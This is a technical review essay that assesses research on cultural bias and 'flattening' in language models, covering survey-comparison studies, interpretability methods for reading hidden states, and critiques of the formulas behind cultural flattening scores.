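Better language skills don't reliably bring a model closer to local values. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, asked models in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic. They compared the share of imagined people in favour with real survey results. Among Google's Gemma models, those with better language skills matched local opinion more closely in all four languages. Among OpenAI's models this was true only in English, and in Dutch the more skilled models did worse.

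In Dutch, five of the six models were closer to American opinion than to opinion in the Netherlands. The same pattern held for three models in Danish and none in Portuguese. Dutch and Danish aren't obscure languages, so a shortage of text doesn't explain this very well. The models also often contradicted themselves when asked about the same topic again. Rystrøm and colleagues found that a model's consistency predicted its match with local opinion better than its language skills did.

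### Compression in older and newer models

Models from 2024 and earlier seem to have placed countries closer together than surveys do. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) had ten of these models answer social psychologist Geert Hofstede's 24-question survey as an average person from each of 20 countries. The models' answers clustered the countries near the middle of almost all of the survey's six cultural dimensions. The models seemed to represent India best, but only because India's scores are close to the international average.

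To correct for this, Sukiennik and colleagues divided each country's distance from the average by the models' error. A model that always gave the average would score 1. The United States scored 1.99, and Germany, Japan, India and Spain scored slightly above 1. The other 15 countries scored below 1, with Bangladesh lowest at 0.59, so always giving the average would have been more accurate for those countries. Compression towards the true average can't produce a score below 1, so the models must also have been biased or have mixed countries up.

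These models had to choose one option per question, which may have added to the compression, because two countries with averages of 1.8 and 2.3 could both come out as 2. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, also used single answers. They gave six small open models the profiles of survey respondents from 14 countries and measured how much the answers differed between people from different countries. The real respondents scored 37.9, and the models scored between 17.5 and 31.2, before further training reduced the figure to below 11. But these scores also include the kind of individual disagreement found between people in the same country. A model that gives typical answers for each profile will miss some of this variation, so its low score doesn't show how much closer it has placed the countries.

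Daryani and colleagues avoid both problems by asking for the whole distribution of answers. Their spread ratios, with 95% confidence intervals, are:

| Model | Tradition axis | Self-expression axis | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 1.09 (0.98–1.23) | 0.97 (0.88–1.06) | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.65 (0.59–0.73) | 0.89 (0.80–1.00) | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.02 (0.90–1.17) | 0.91 (0.81–1.04) | 0.19 |
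| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.89 (0.78–1.01) | 0.77 (0.67–0.93) | 0.24 |

Only three of the eight ratios are significantly below 1, so compression isn't a general feature of these models. Claude's 0.65 on the tradition axis and Qwen's 0.77 on self-expression show clear compression. Claude's 0.89 on self-expression is barely significant, and it rose to 0.95 and was no longer significant when the prompt also named the year of the latest survey. Gemini and GPT-5.5 show no significant compression on either axis, even though GPT-5.5 has a clear bias towards self-expression values.

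The errors also don't follow the amount of text in a country's language. The models placed Iran, Brazil and Kyrgyzstan most accurately, with average errors of about 0.1. They did worst on Thailand (0.40), South Korea (0.35), Japan (0.34) and Taiwan (0.31). There is far more web text in Japanese than in Kyrgyz, though models can also learn about Kyrgyzstan from Russian text. The errors for Russia and Kyrgyzstan were both small, so there is no sign that the models replaced Kyrgyz values with Russian ones, unless people in the two countries give similar answers.

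These results may be too favourable to the models. The survey's findings are public, and the models may have been trained on text about them. The sample also includes only countries with at least three surveys since about 1999, which leaves out Mongolia, Azerbaijan and Ethiopia. Models could do worse on countries that researchers seldom survey.

### Moral judgments in many languages

A single ratio may not show which countries have moved closer together. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, compared countries pair by pair. They asked GPT-4o-mini how justifiable 13 actions are, from fare-dodging to euthanasia, in the languages interviewers had used in each country. The prompts didn't name a country. The distance between two countries is the root mean square of the differences between their answers. With only two questions,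 for example, differences of three points and one point would give a distance of √((9 + 1) / 2), or about 2.2.

Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) countries were closer to many non-WEIRD countries in the model than in the surveys. Distances within each group were about the same or slightly larger.

Most of the convergence came from questions about homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex. In every language, GPT-4o-mini's answers to these stayed close to the range found in WEIRD countries. People in those countries tend to be more accepting, so the model should be more permissive than people elsewhere, although one passage in the paper says the opposite. The model condemned bribery, tax fraud and fare-dodging more strongly than people do almost everywhere. On political violence, its answers varied more between countries than survey responses do.

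Part of the convergence results from the study's design. The model's answers for a country are an average of its answers in that country's survey languages. Interviewers in Kenya used English for 86% of questionnaires, so the model's answers for Kenya are mostly the same English answers used for Britain. Brazil and Portugal have identical answers because they share Portuguese. Shared languages can't explain why answers in so many other languages also fell within the WEIRD range. But no prompt named a country, so the result is closer to a default set of answers than to evidence that the model absorbs one country into another. GPT-4o-mini might have answered quite differently if asked what Kenyans think.

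### Countries that change

Daryani and colleagues tested whether models' descriptions of countries reflect social change. They compared each description with up to four surveys of the country from between about 1999 and 2023. When the prompt gave no year, the descriptions matched a survey that was on average 4.5 years (Gemini) to 7 years (Claude) older than the latest one. Claude's description was closest to the latest survey for only 36% of the countries that had changed noticeably.

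The team then named the year of each survey in the prompt. For the ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, the models reproduced between 45% (Claude) and 68% (Qwen) of that movement. But for four countries that had barely changed, including Russia and the Philippines, all four models showed more movement than the surveys did.

One explanation is that the models apply a general trend of modernisation to every country. Most of the 40 countries did move towards secular and self-expression values, so a model could get the direction right without any country-specific information. To test this, the team shuffled the periods, so that a model's change for 2005 to 2012 might be compared with the real change from 2012 to 2017. Shuffling should make the match worse if a model's answers reflect when each country changed. It did for Gemini and, barely, for Claude, but not significantly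 for GPT-5.5 or Qwen. Among the 14 countries with four surveys, which allow a better test, the match also got significantly worse for GPT-5.5.

Six countries had changed direction, and the models mostly did not reproduce this. Only four of the 24 country-model pairs showed both a sharp turn at the right time and at least half of the real movement. Claude placed Zimbabwe's reversal at the right survey but reproduced only 19% of the movement.

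Daryani and colleagues call this "temporal flattening". It differs from cultural flattening because a model that describes Zimbabwe with outdated Zimbabwean values isn't using another country's values. Applying the same trend to every country is closer to cultural flattening, because it replaces local history with a general pattern.

### When the format changes the answer

All of these studies assume that a model's answers to survey questions reflect something stable, but *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that they often don't. In tests of five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reversing the order of the options or asking for an option's number instead of its text often shifted answers by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is the standard deviation between countries in the human data, so a trivial change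 of format can shift a model's answers by more than the difference between two typical countries.

Less direct tests were no more stable. Khan and colleagues had models choose between job application letters that expressed opposite values, such as a long-term and a short-term outlook. Asking models for reasons before the rating shifted their average preference between the long-term and short-term letters by 0.77, on a scale from −1 to 1. In another test, GPT-4o seemed to value lives in some countries more than in others, as an earlier study had reported. But when the team added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

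They also told models to answer as people from each of 15 countries. The distance between models and people was about six times the average distance between countries. After they optimised the prompt, it was still almost twice that average. By this measure, people in another country chosen at random were a better guide to a country's opinions than a model told to answer as someone from that country.

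Khan and colleagues grouped countries by one or two of Hofstede's six cultural dimensions and found that the groups hardly resembled those based on all six. A map with two axes may therefore miss a lot of what separates countries, whether the answers come from people or models.

Khan and colleagues don't conclude that such comparisons are worthless. If a change of format moves every country by the same amount, it alters the bias but not the spread ratio, so the small biases that Daryani and colleagues report, some only 0.05, are much less reliable than their ratios. Daryani and colleagues used only one format. They cite evidence that rewording the prompt hardly matters, but that evidence consists of high correlations, which can stay high even if the spread changes.

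Format effects that differ from country to country are a more serious problem for the ratio, because they act as random errors, which spread countries out and can hide compression. But errors large enough to hide strong compression would also put countries far from their surveyed positions. The average errors of Gemini and GPT-5.5 are too small for that, so their ratios near 1 are probably reliable. Claude's ratio of 0.65 can't come from the format alone, since the other models answered the same prompts, but the format may have affected Claude differently. Only a test with several formats would show whether it did.

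The most secure finding is that models distinguish between countries. Naming the country brought all four models closer to its surveyed position, by 0.32 to 0.38 on average. Wording alone could shift the answers, but it could hardly shift those for 40 countries towards 40 different correct positions. The finding seems to contradict the imitation test by Khan and colleagues, but the models they tested were older and had to choose one option, which can't match a national average that falls between two options.

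Tao and colleagues averaged their results over ten wordings for all models but GPT-3, and the gap between Finland and Jordan is very large, so the broad pattern probably holds for those models. The difference between GPT-4o's distance from Finland (0.20) and from Andorra (0.21) is too small to be meaningful. Vicario and colleagues used one model and one format, and their finding on political violence comes from a single question.

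### Countries without one shared answer

A national average can also describe an opinion that nobody holds. If half a country rates divorce 1 and the other half rates it 10, the average is 5.5. Cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology, tests whether a group has a shared answer. It measures how closely each person's answers agree with everyone else's. If one underlying pattern explains most of the agreement, the group has a consensus. The method then estimates the shared answers, giving more weight to people whose answers are closer to that pattern.

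Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, applied the method to survey data from ten countries on 12 subjects. For comparison, they asked ten models each question with six different prompts and treated the 60 sets of answers as a population. They then checked whether people and models shared the same consensus answers and whether agreement was stronger within one group than within the other.

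The results depended on the subject. On religion and corruption, the models' shared answers matched the human ones on at least 80% of questions, but the models agreed with one another more than people did. Pothugunta and Lalor call this consensus inflation. On science and technology, the models also agreed with one another more than people did, but their shared answers matched the human ones on fewer than half of the questions. On happiness, the models' answers again matched the human ones on fewer than half of the questions, and the models agreed with one another less than people did, especially in countries with little ethnic diversity.

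Consensus inflation would be flattening within countries, which the spread ratio can't detect. A model could keep Malaysia and Peru the right distance apart while portraying Malaysians as far more united than they are. But agreement between ten models doesn't measure how much disagreement any one model would attribute to a population. Each model gave one answer per prompt, usually a typical one, so some inflation was almost inevitable. Daryani and colleagues have better data for this, because their models estimated how many people would choose each option. They reduced those estimates to averages, but comparing the full distributions with the survey responses would show whether a model underestimates disagreement within a country.

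## The cultural flattening score and its three versions

Yu and colleagues devised the cultural flattening (CF) score to look for overlap between countries inside a model, whereas survey comparisons test what the model writes about them. They introduced the score in August 2025 in the first version of *Entangled in Representations*, changed its formula in the second version and dropped the score from the third, which they published in 2026 under a new title.

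Both formulas compare lists of items, such as foods and games, that a model associates with each country. A procedure called CultureScope extracts the lists from the model's hidden states. (*CultureScope* (2025), a set of test questions about cultures, is a separate work that happens to have the same name.)

### Reading a hidden state

CultureScope builds on *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024), which uses a model to put its own hidden states into words. A researcher runs the model on a text, such as "Mongolia", and stores the hidden state of the last token at some layer. The researcher then runs the model on a second text, the inspection prompt, such as "The capital of X is", where X is a placeholder. Activation patching replaces the placeholder's hidden state with the stored one, and the model continues from there. If it writes "Ulaanbaatar", the stored state held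 enough information for the model to produce the right answer.

However, the stored state might only identify Mongolia, and the layers after the insertion might supply the capital. Ghandeharioun and colleagues point this out, and claim only that the model can decode the information from the stored state with the help of its later layers.

A reading can also show the wrong country simply because the model has not yet combined the words of a name. When the team read the last token of "Alexander the Great" layer by layer, the first layers produced Great Britain, later ones produced the Great Depression, and Alexander appeared only after that. A method that counted the early readings would link a Macedonian king to Britain, although the model identifies him correctly a few layers later.

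### From an answer to a list

CultureScope has four steps:

1. The model answers a question about a country, for example about popular sports in Azerbaijan.
2. The procedure takes the hidden states of the nouns and verbs in the answer and adds them up, one layer at a time.
3. It inserts each sum into an inspection prompt that makes the model list related items.
4. It removes items that seem unrelated.

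Yu and colleagues did this with 5,726 questions from BLEnD, covering 14 countries and regions, and with 1,862 texts from Naous and Xu's collection of Arab and Western names, covering 14 countries. They used Llama 3.1, Aya Expanse and Qwen2.5, the same models as in their multiple-choice test.

The sum in the second step comes from *Unveiling LLMs* (2024), in which Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues used it to study how Llama 2 judges whether claims are true. They counted only the last token of each noun or verb, because earlier research had found that a model's information about a name collects there. Including every token made the readings worse.

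Their results also suggest that a summed state can lose a lot of information. The readings included a verdict on the claim, which Bronzini and colleagues compared with the model's own. On general factual claims, the readings matched the model's verdict in an average of 54% of layers when the model had judged the claim true, but in only 14% when it had judged the claim false. Early layers may not contain a verdict yet, but 14% is still low.

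The inspection prompt in the third step contains a request for associated words and three examples, with the placeholder at the end. The examples pair Syria with Oman, Jordan, Turkey and other places in the region, Leonardo DiCaprio with other film stars, and Samsung with phones, televisions, rival brands and South Korea. *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?* (Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024), an introduction to Patchscopes by some of its developers, also includes a prompt with Syria, DiCaprio and Samsung as the examples.

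These examples could affect the lists, because if the inserted state contains little that the model can use, the model may just continue the pattern with more West Asian countries, actors or electronics. If this happens mostly with thinly documented countries, their lists would resemble one another for a reason unrelated to culture. Repeating the procedure with other examples would show how large the problem is. Hussein and colleagues say there are no general guidelines yet for writing inspection prompts.

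In the last step, a separate model rates how closely each item is related in meaning, and the procedure discards items rated below a threshold. The threshold is the average rating of all generated items, which was about 0.33 for Llama 3.1 on BLEnD. This threshold removes a large share of the items even if most of them are relevant. It also removes more from countries whose items are vague, which are likely to be the ones the model knows least about.

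### Do the lists show what a model knows?

To check the lists, Yu and colleagues also rated a set of irrelevant items. These averaged about 0.15 for all three models on BLEnD, less than half the average for the lists. The gap was smaller on the texts from Naous and Xu, and for Qwen2.5 in Arabic it almost vanished, at 0.17 against 0.15. However, the Arabic figures came from a different rating model, so they may not be comparable with the others.

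They also gave the items back to the models as hints. If the items are relevant, they should help a model answer, or at least not distract it. For comparison, the team used statements from CANDLE, a large collection of claims about cultures drawn from Common Crawl. On the texts from Naous and Xu, where the task is to pick out a name, the scores were:

| Prompt | Llama 3.1 | Aya Expanse | Qwen2.5 |
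|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.713 | 0.702 | 0.668 |
| Country named | 0.680 | 0.728 | 0.715 |
| Country named, CANDLE hints | 0.564 | 0.696 | 0.647 |
| Country named, CultureScope hints | 0.652 | 0.717 | 0.666 |

CultureScope's hints did better than CANDLE's in all three models, so the lists are probably not random. But the hints come in a prompt that also names the country, and every model scored higher when the prompt named the country without giving hints. The test is also easy to pass without cultural knowledge, because the answer is in the text. It can show that the items aren't very distracting, but not that they are what the model knows about a country.

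A more basic doubt is whether readings of this kind reveal anything that the original text doesn't. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, using six kinds of facts, including which country a food comes from. On the foods, Patchscopes readings of Llama 3.1 were right 21% of the time. The same model was right 58% of the time when given only the text and the question, with no access to hidden states. Over all six kinds, the figures were 38% and 64%.

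Li and colleagues then trained models to reconstruct the original words from a single hidden state, and had a model answer from the reconstruction. On the foods, this worked at least as well as Patchscopes. A reading may therefore recover little more than the input words, to which the model doing the reading adds its own associations. When that model had learned different facts from the model being read, its answers often reflected its own facts.

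In CultureScope, the same model does both jobs, so every item on a list comes from that model. But the model may not have used those associations when it answered the question. CultureScope extracted the most items from the early layers, where a hidden state still largely reflects the word itself. A simple control would be to ask the model in plain text for words associated with its answer. If those lists gave the same CF scores, the hidden states would have added nothing.

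### Version 1: one shared mention is enough

The CF score compares two lists. The target country is the one whose knowledge the researcher examines, and the source country is the one where the researcher looks for overlap. In version 1, each item on the target's list has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The formula is:

CF(target, source) = sum of the target's weights for all non-universal items that occur at least once under the source

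Universal items are those that the model lists for countries in general, so sharing them means little.

Suppose the target's weights are 0.4 for carpets, 0.3 for tea, 0.2 for chess and 0.1 for pomegranates, and tea is universal. If the source's list includes chess and pomegranates, the score is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. If carpets also appear just once among hundreds of items under the source, the score rises to 0.7, the highest possible value for this target, because the formula adds an item's full weight even if the item occurs only once.

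Long lists therefore attract high scores. Suppose the source has no special connection with the target, and each place on its list has a 1% chance of holding any given item of the target's. On average, the score would be:

| Length of the source's list | Expected CF score |
|---|---|
| 20 items | 0.13 |
| 100 items | 0.44 |
| 300 items | 0.67 |

With this formula, Yu and colleagues found high scores for Western and high-resource cultures and low scores for low-resource ones. Iran, the United States and China were the main sources. This pattern could reflect dominance by well-documented countries, or the model could just have more to list about the United States than about Ethiopia. The score can't distinguish these two explanations.

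### Version 2: both countries need a surplus

Version 2 takes list length into account by using a calculation from the chi-square test, a standard way of checking whether counts differ from what chance would produce. For each item and country, it starts with an expected count:

expected = length of the country's list × mentions of the item in all lists / length of all lists

The item's contribution for that country is then:

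contribution = (actual − expected)² / expected

The score from country A to country B is the sum of A's contributions, but only for items that exceed their expected count under both A and B. Here is an example with one item, chess, and three countries:

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of list | 10 | 30 | 60 | 100 |
| Chess, actual | 4 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Chess, expected | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
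| Contribution | 9 | 3 | 6 | |

Chess appears more often than expected under A and B, so the score is 9 from A to B and 3 from B to A. C's contribution of 6 doesn't count because C has fewer mentions than expected.

A stray mention under a country with a long list no longer matters much, because it will normally fall below the expected count, but rare items are still a problem. If the model names pomegranates once under A, once under B and never under C, the expected count for A is only 0.2, and the contribution is (1 − 0.2)² / 0.2 = 3.2. Three such coincidences would add more to the score than chess does. Statisticians usually distrust chi-square results when many expected counts are below about five, and lists of foods and games are bound to contain many items that appear only once or twice.

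The result also depends on which other countries are in the data. Without C, there are 40 items, ten of them chess, so the expected counts are 2.5 for A and 7.5 for B. A is still above its expected count, but B, with 6, is now below, and the score falls to zero in both directions. This always happens with two countries, because the expected counts add up to the actual total, so a surplus in one country means a deficit in the other.

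Replacing C with a different country can have the same effect. If the replacement has 60 items and ten of them are chess, B's expected count rises to 6, which equals its actual count. The link between A and B disappears, although neither of their lists has changed.

### Who is linked to whom

In version 2, Yu and colleagues found weak links into the United States and the United Kingdom, and strong ones from China to South Korea and from Iran to Azerbaijan. These results are nearly the opposite of those in version 1. The new formula is the most likely reason, and if so, long lists at least partly caused the earlier dominance of Western and high-resource cultures.

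But the weak links into the United States don't rule out that the model defaults to American customs. Suppose it falls back on American food whenever it lacks information, so that hamburgers make up a tenth of every country's list. No country then has more hamburgers than expected, and the score is zero. Version 2 detects only items that a few countries share and the rest do not, so it misses more American customs the more evenly they are spread across the lists.

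The choice of countries explains the strong links. In the BLEnD data that Yu and colleagues used, China and South Korea are the only East Asian countries, and Iran and Azerbaijan are the only West Asian ones. So anything typical of East Asia will look like a special link between China and South Korea.

Suppose the model lists 30 items for each of the 14 countries, and chopsticks come up five times under China, five times under South Korea and nowhere else. Chopsticks then add about 26 to the score in either direction. If Japan were included as a fifteenth country and also had five mentions, they would add only 16. Adding Russia and Türkiye might weaken the link between Iran and Azerbaijan in the same way, or replace it with stronger ones.

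### What the direction of a link means

A link "from China to South Korea" sounds as if Chinese customs had displaced Korean ones in the model. The formula doesn't support such a reading. The items that count are the same in both directions, and only the weights differ. The contribution can be rewritten to show what the weights depend on:

contribution = *n* × (*r* − *p*)² / *p*

Here *n* is the length of the country's list, *r* is the item's share of that list and *p* is its share of all the lists combined. The score from A to B is higher than the score from B to A if the shared items take up a larger share of A's list than of B's, or if A's list is longer. Neither condition indicates where the items came from.

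Suppose the Korean game Yutnori appears six times under South Korea, twice under China and never under the other 12 countries, with 30 items for each country. The expected count for each country is about 0.6. The contributions are 51.6 for South Korea and 3.6 for China, so the strong link runs from South Korea to China. In this case, the link starts at the country the item comes from.

In the chess example, A could just as well be the borrower and B the lender. A might be a thinly documented country for which the model can produce only ten items, four of them chess, which it learned from text about B. The score from A to B would then be the higher one, even though A borrowed from B. With the same formula, a strong link from China to South Korea could mean that the model describes South Korea through China or China through South Korea.

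A rising CF score may also be a sign that the model is getting better, because the score doesn't distinguish between correct and incorrect shared items. Iranians and Azerbaijanis both celebrate Nowruz, the spring new year. China and South Korea share the lunar new year and an autumn harvest festival. If a model starts listing Nowruz as an Azerbaijani holiday, its description of Azerbaijan becomes more accurate, but the overlap with Iran also increases.

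The links are evidence that, compared with the other countries in the data, the model associates some of the same things with China and South Korea. To show absorption, researchers would have to ask people in both countries in a linked pair whether they recognise the shared items as theirs. Nowruz would be excluded because Iranians and Azerbaijanis would each accept it, while Yutnori would count as evidence because Koreans would recognise it and Chinese respondents presumably wouldn't. Researchers would then infer the direction of absorption from these judgments instead of the weights.

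### Why little-known countries have few links

The least-documented countries had low scores in version 1 and narrow links in version 2. This is more likely because their lists contain too little to overlap with anything than because models keep these countries distinct.

In version 2, an item's contribution to the score grows in proportion to the length of the list. Suppose an item makes up 2% of all lists combined. It contributes 32 if it makes up 10% of a list of 100 items, but only 16 if it makes up 20% of a list of ten. The country with the short list gets half the score even though the shared item makes up twice as much of its list.

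Vague answers have a similar effect. Generic foods such as chicken and rice, which dominated OLMo's answers about what people eat, are treated as universal in version 1 and rarely exceed their expected count in version 2. A model that gives mostly vague answers about Ethiopia represents the country badly, but Ethiopia's CF score will hardly reflect this. Refusals don't appear in the score either.

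Yu and colleagues leave countries with below-average scores out of their diagrams. This makes the least-documented countries even harder to judge, because a missing country may have a distinct profile or almost none.

Part of this would be easy to correct. Dividing a country's score by the sum of its contributions for all items above their expected count would give the share of its distinctive knowledge that overlaps with another country. That share wouldn't automatically rise with the length of the list. It would be unreliable for countries with few distinctive items, so each share should appear with a margin of error and the length of the country's list. Another option is to draw random samples of equal size from every list before comparing them.

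Thin knowledge may not fully explain wrong answers. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026), which examines knowledge of mythology in 18 open models, attributes most of the problem to the final step, where the model turns its hidden state into a word. The right information is often present before that step but lost during it.

This would be a problem for CultureScope, because it reads the hidden states of words the model has already written. If a model had the right Ethiopian dish available but wrote a Kenyan one, CultureScope would add the Kenyan dish, and whatever the model associates with it, to the list for Ethiopia, so an error in choosing the word would look like flattened knowledge.

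### Attention to other countries' answers

For their multiple-choice questions, Yu and colleagues used a second internal measure, the attention contribution score, adapted from earlier work by Yuksekgonul and others. The score estimates how much each option adds, through the attention component, to the hidden state from which the model produces its answer. For an option with several tokens, they took the highest value among them. They then rescaled the values within each question to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

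For questions about low-resource countries, the team compared wrong options from high-resource countries with wrong options from other low-resource countries. The difference was significant in all three models (*p* < 0.000001), which the team interprets as a strong bias towards high-resource cultures. The difference between middle-resource and low-resource options was significant in Aya Expanse and Qwen2.5 but not in Llama 3.1.

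They also report a bias towards the West, but the evidence for it is slight. For questions about South, East and West Asia, they compared attention to options from the same region with attention to European and American options. Only two of the 18 comparisons were significant, both for Qwen2.5 on questions about South Asia, and about one would be expected by chance.

The team scores a long option by its highest token value, but this probably doesn't explain the high-resource result. Options with more tokens have more chances of a high score, and models tend to split rare words into more tokens, which should favour answers from low-resource countries. But common words may receive more attention regardless of country, and "pizza" is more common than "injera" in almost any English text. Comparing equally common words from different countries would separate the effect of word frequency from the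 effect of country.

More attention also didn't lead to many more wrong choices. In the multiple-choice test, models chose the high-resource option only slightly more often than the other wrong options. The measure may help explain why a model chose a wrong answer, but on its own it isn't evidence that the model describes one country through another.

### The 2026 revision

In 2026, Yu, Arora and colleagues published the third version as *CulTrace*. It replaces CultureScope with separately trained decoders that put each layer's hidden states into words, and it no longer reports a CF score. They made the change partly because they now consider Patchscopes too limited, since it reads single tokens and misses information spread over several. Summing nouns and verbs had been a way around this limit.

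*CulTrace* also covers ten countries per dataset instead of 14. It keeps BLEnD but replaces the texts from Naous and Xu with questions based on CANDLE. Of the three earlier models, it keeps only Llama 3.1. Because the method, most of the models and part of the data changed, the new results can't directly confirm or refute the old scores.

The three versions are cited as the same paper, so a reader who follows a reference to the CF score may now arrive at a version that doesn't contain it. Anyone who cites a result needs to name the version, because "the model's main sources are Iran, the United States and China" and "links into the United States are weak" are both results from this one paper.

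### Another score with the same name

*Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) uses a "Cultural Flattening Score" that shares only its name with the other two formulas. The study examines how a language model in some commercial image generators rewrites the user's request before the picture is drawn, a step most users never see. The researchers submitted 280 everyday scenes, such as "a living room", to DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image 1.5. They submitted each scene once in English with no place named, and once for each of 31 pairings of a country or territory with a language, such as a living room in Italy, in Italian.

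They then collected the words that the rewriting had added and calculated the score for each pairing:

score = (prevalence + spread) / 2

Prevalence is the share of the added vocabulary that is distinctive of the country, meaning that the rewriting adds it often for this country and seldom for others. Spread is the share of the 280 scenes that contain at least one of the ten most distinctive words. If "snow" appears in Finnish scenes about politics, advertising and family life, Finland's spread is high.

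The score measures something close to narrowing, because it involves no source country whose customs could replace those of a target country. Snow, for example, is an accurate detail for Finland, but the problem is that it appears everywhere in descriptions of the country.

Swiss and Nordic contexts had the highest scores, up to 0.55 for Swedish-language requests about Finland. The United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest averages. Switzerland and Finland are well documented, so this flattening doesn't seem to depend on a lack of text. Less wealthy countries are affected as well. Requests about Egypt produced pyramids and sphinxes, and requests about Mexico produced sombreros and cacti.

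The ranking depends on how the score combines prevalence and spread. Urman and colleagues write that only high values of both together indicate flattening, and that they chose the ordinary average to penalise an imbalance between the two, but an ordinary average doesn't do that. A context with 18% prevalence and 90% spread scores 0.54, ahead of one with 40% and 60%, which scores 0.50. The geometric mean (the square root of the product) does penalise imbalance and would reverse the order, with scores of 0.40 and 0.49. In the highest-scoring contexts, spread was 77 to 96%, but prevalence was only 15 to 22%. The Swiss and Nordic results are better described as a few clichés in nearly every scene than as a generally narrow vocabulary.

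The study includes a causal test, a strength that the work on the CF score lacks. The team gave the original and rewritten requests to SDXL Lightning and Flux 2, two image models that have no rewriting step. A third model described the pictures, and the team calculated the score from the descriptions. With the rewritten requests, the average score rose from 0.75 to 0.86 for SDXL Lightning and from 0.85 to 0.98 for Flux 2. Kangaroos appeared as a distinctive feature of Australia only after the rewriting.

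The main test covered only English requests about the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India. For India, the image models added details such as bindis and dhotis even without the rewriting, and the rewriting added marigolds and the Taj Mahal.

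## Where in the model the right country appears and where it is lost

The CF score doesn't show where a model goes wrong between question and answer. Two studies from 2026 looked for that point and reached different conclusions. *CulTrace*, by Yu and colleagues, places the failure in the middle layers, where a model seems to settle on a country. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* places it at the final step, when the model chooses a word. If the right Algerian dish never appears in a model's hidden states, the model probably needs more text about Algeria, but if the dish appears there and the model writes something else, a better way of getting it out may be enough.

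### A decoder for every layer

For *CulTrace*, Yu and colleagues trained 102 decoders, one for each layer of three open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters. Each decoder is a copy of the model whose layer it decodes, with a small set of extra weights. It learned to describe hidden states in words by training on questions and answers about them.

The model receives a question followed by an instruction to think about the answer, give it as a single term and explain it. The team takes a layer's hidden states from the instruction tokens only and inserts them into that layer's decoder. When the team also included the hidden states from the question's tokens, the decoder just recovered the question from them and answered it.

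Another model then labelled each reading as naming the right country, a related one or an unrelated one. Its labels were about 97% accurate on the readings where two human judges agreed. On average, unrelated and neighbouring countries appeared in earlier layers than the right country, and the answer appeared later still.

The team also asked the decoders directly which culture the model was representing, and calculated how often they named the right one across all layers. The table gives both results for the 32-layer Llama on the BLEnD questions. The third column shows what the percentage would be if every reading from the country's average first layer onwards named that country.

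| Country | Average first layer | Expected from then on (%) | Readings naming the country (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 12.8 | 60 | 51 |
| United States | 13.2 | 59 | 38 |
| Spain | 13.9 | 57 | 53 |
| South Korea | 15.5 | 52 | 50 |
| Indonesia | 15.6 | 51 | 48 |
| Greece | 15.8 | 51 | 53 |
| Iran | 16.5 | 48 | 40 |
| Ethiopia | 17.9 | 44 | 44 |
| Azerbaijan | 18.4 | 43 | 22 |
| Algeria | 21.9 | 32 | 7 |

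For most countries the last two columns are close, so once the country appears, it mostly stays. Algeria, however, is in only 7% of the readings, when it would be in about a third if it stayed after its late first appearance. The decoders probably never name Algeria for most Algerian questions, and the average first layer comes from the minority where they do. Azerbaijan has a milder version of the same problem.

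The United States also falls short, which thin documentation can't explain. Yu and colleagues suggest that the United States is Llama's unspoken default and so doesn't need to be represented by name. But on their other set of questions, based on CANDLE, Llama's decoders named the United States more reliably than any other country, at 58%. The shortfall may have more to do with BLEnD's everyday questions, where little in an American answer marks it as American.

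The word "Algeria" is in the prompt, so every layer can draw on it through attention even when the country is missing from the readings. The readings show how strongly the country has carried over to a later part of the text, which may or may not affect the answer.

### Algeria and the language ranking

The earlier version of the paper counted Algeria as high-resource because of Arabic. In *CulTrace*, Algeria comes last in all three models on both measures, behind Ethiopia and Azerbaijan, whose main languages are in classes 2 and 1. The paper now lists Algeria among the under-represented cultures.

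Across all ten countries, the rank correlation between the class of the main language and how early the country appears in Llama is 0.54. Excluding Algeria raises it to 0.91.

Peru, which is only in the CANDLE questions, is another exception. It shares Spanish with Spain but appears about four layers later in Llama, and it appears in 33% of decoder readings, compared with 56% for Spain. The gap is wider in the other two models. Both exceptions share a major language with better-documented countries. This fits Algeria's absence from the top five countries in CulturaX's Arabic texts. Researchers who treat Algeria as well documented because Arabic is will misinterpret whatever results they get.

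### Japan in the decoder or in the model

The wrong countries are the part of *CulTrace* that bears most directly on flattening. These are the most frequent ones for Llama on BLEnD, in order:

| Question about | Wrong countries and regions in the readings |
|---|---|
| Algeria | Japan, North Africa, France, Morocco, Middle East |
| Azerbaijan | Japan, Russia, Turkey, Kazakhstan, Caucasus |
| Ethiopia | Japan, Africa, South Africa, Kenya, United States |
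| China | Japan, Asia, Australia, United States, South Korea |
| South Korea | Japan, United States, Asia, China, Australia |
| United States | Japan, Western, United Kingdom, China, Canada |

Japan leads the list for all ten countries. Yu and colleagues interpret this as Llama's default culture and compare it with the finding by Fernandez de Landa and colleagues that models often choose Japan when a prompt leaves the place open. That finding could equally count against their interpretation, because the decoder is itself a copy of Llama that is asked to name a culture. If the hidden state contains little that the decoder can use, it has to choose a culture more or less freely, and models tend to choose Japan in that situation.

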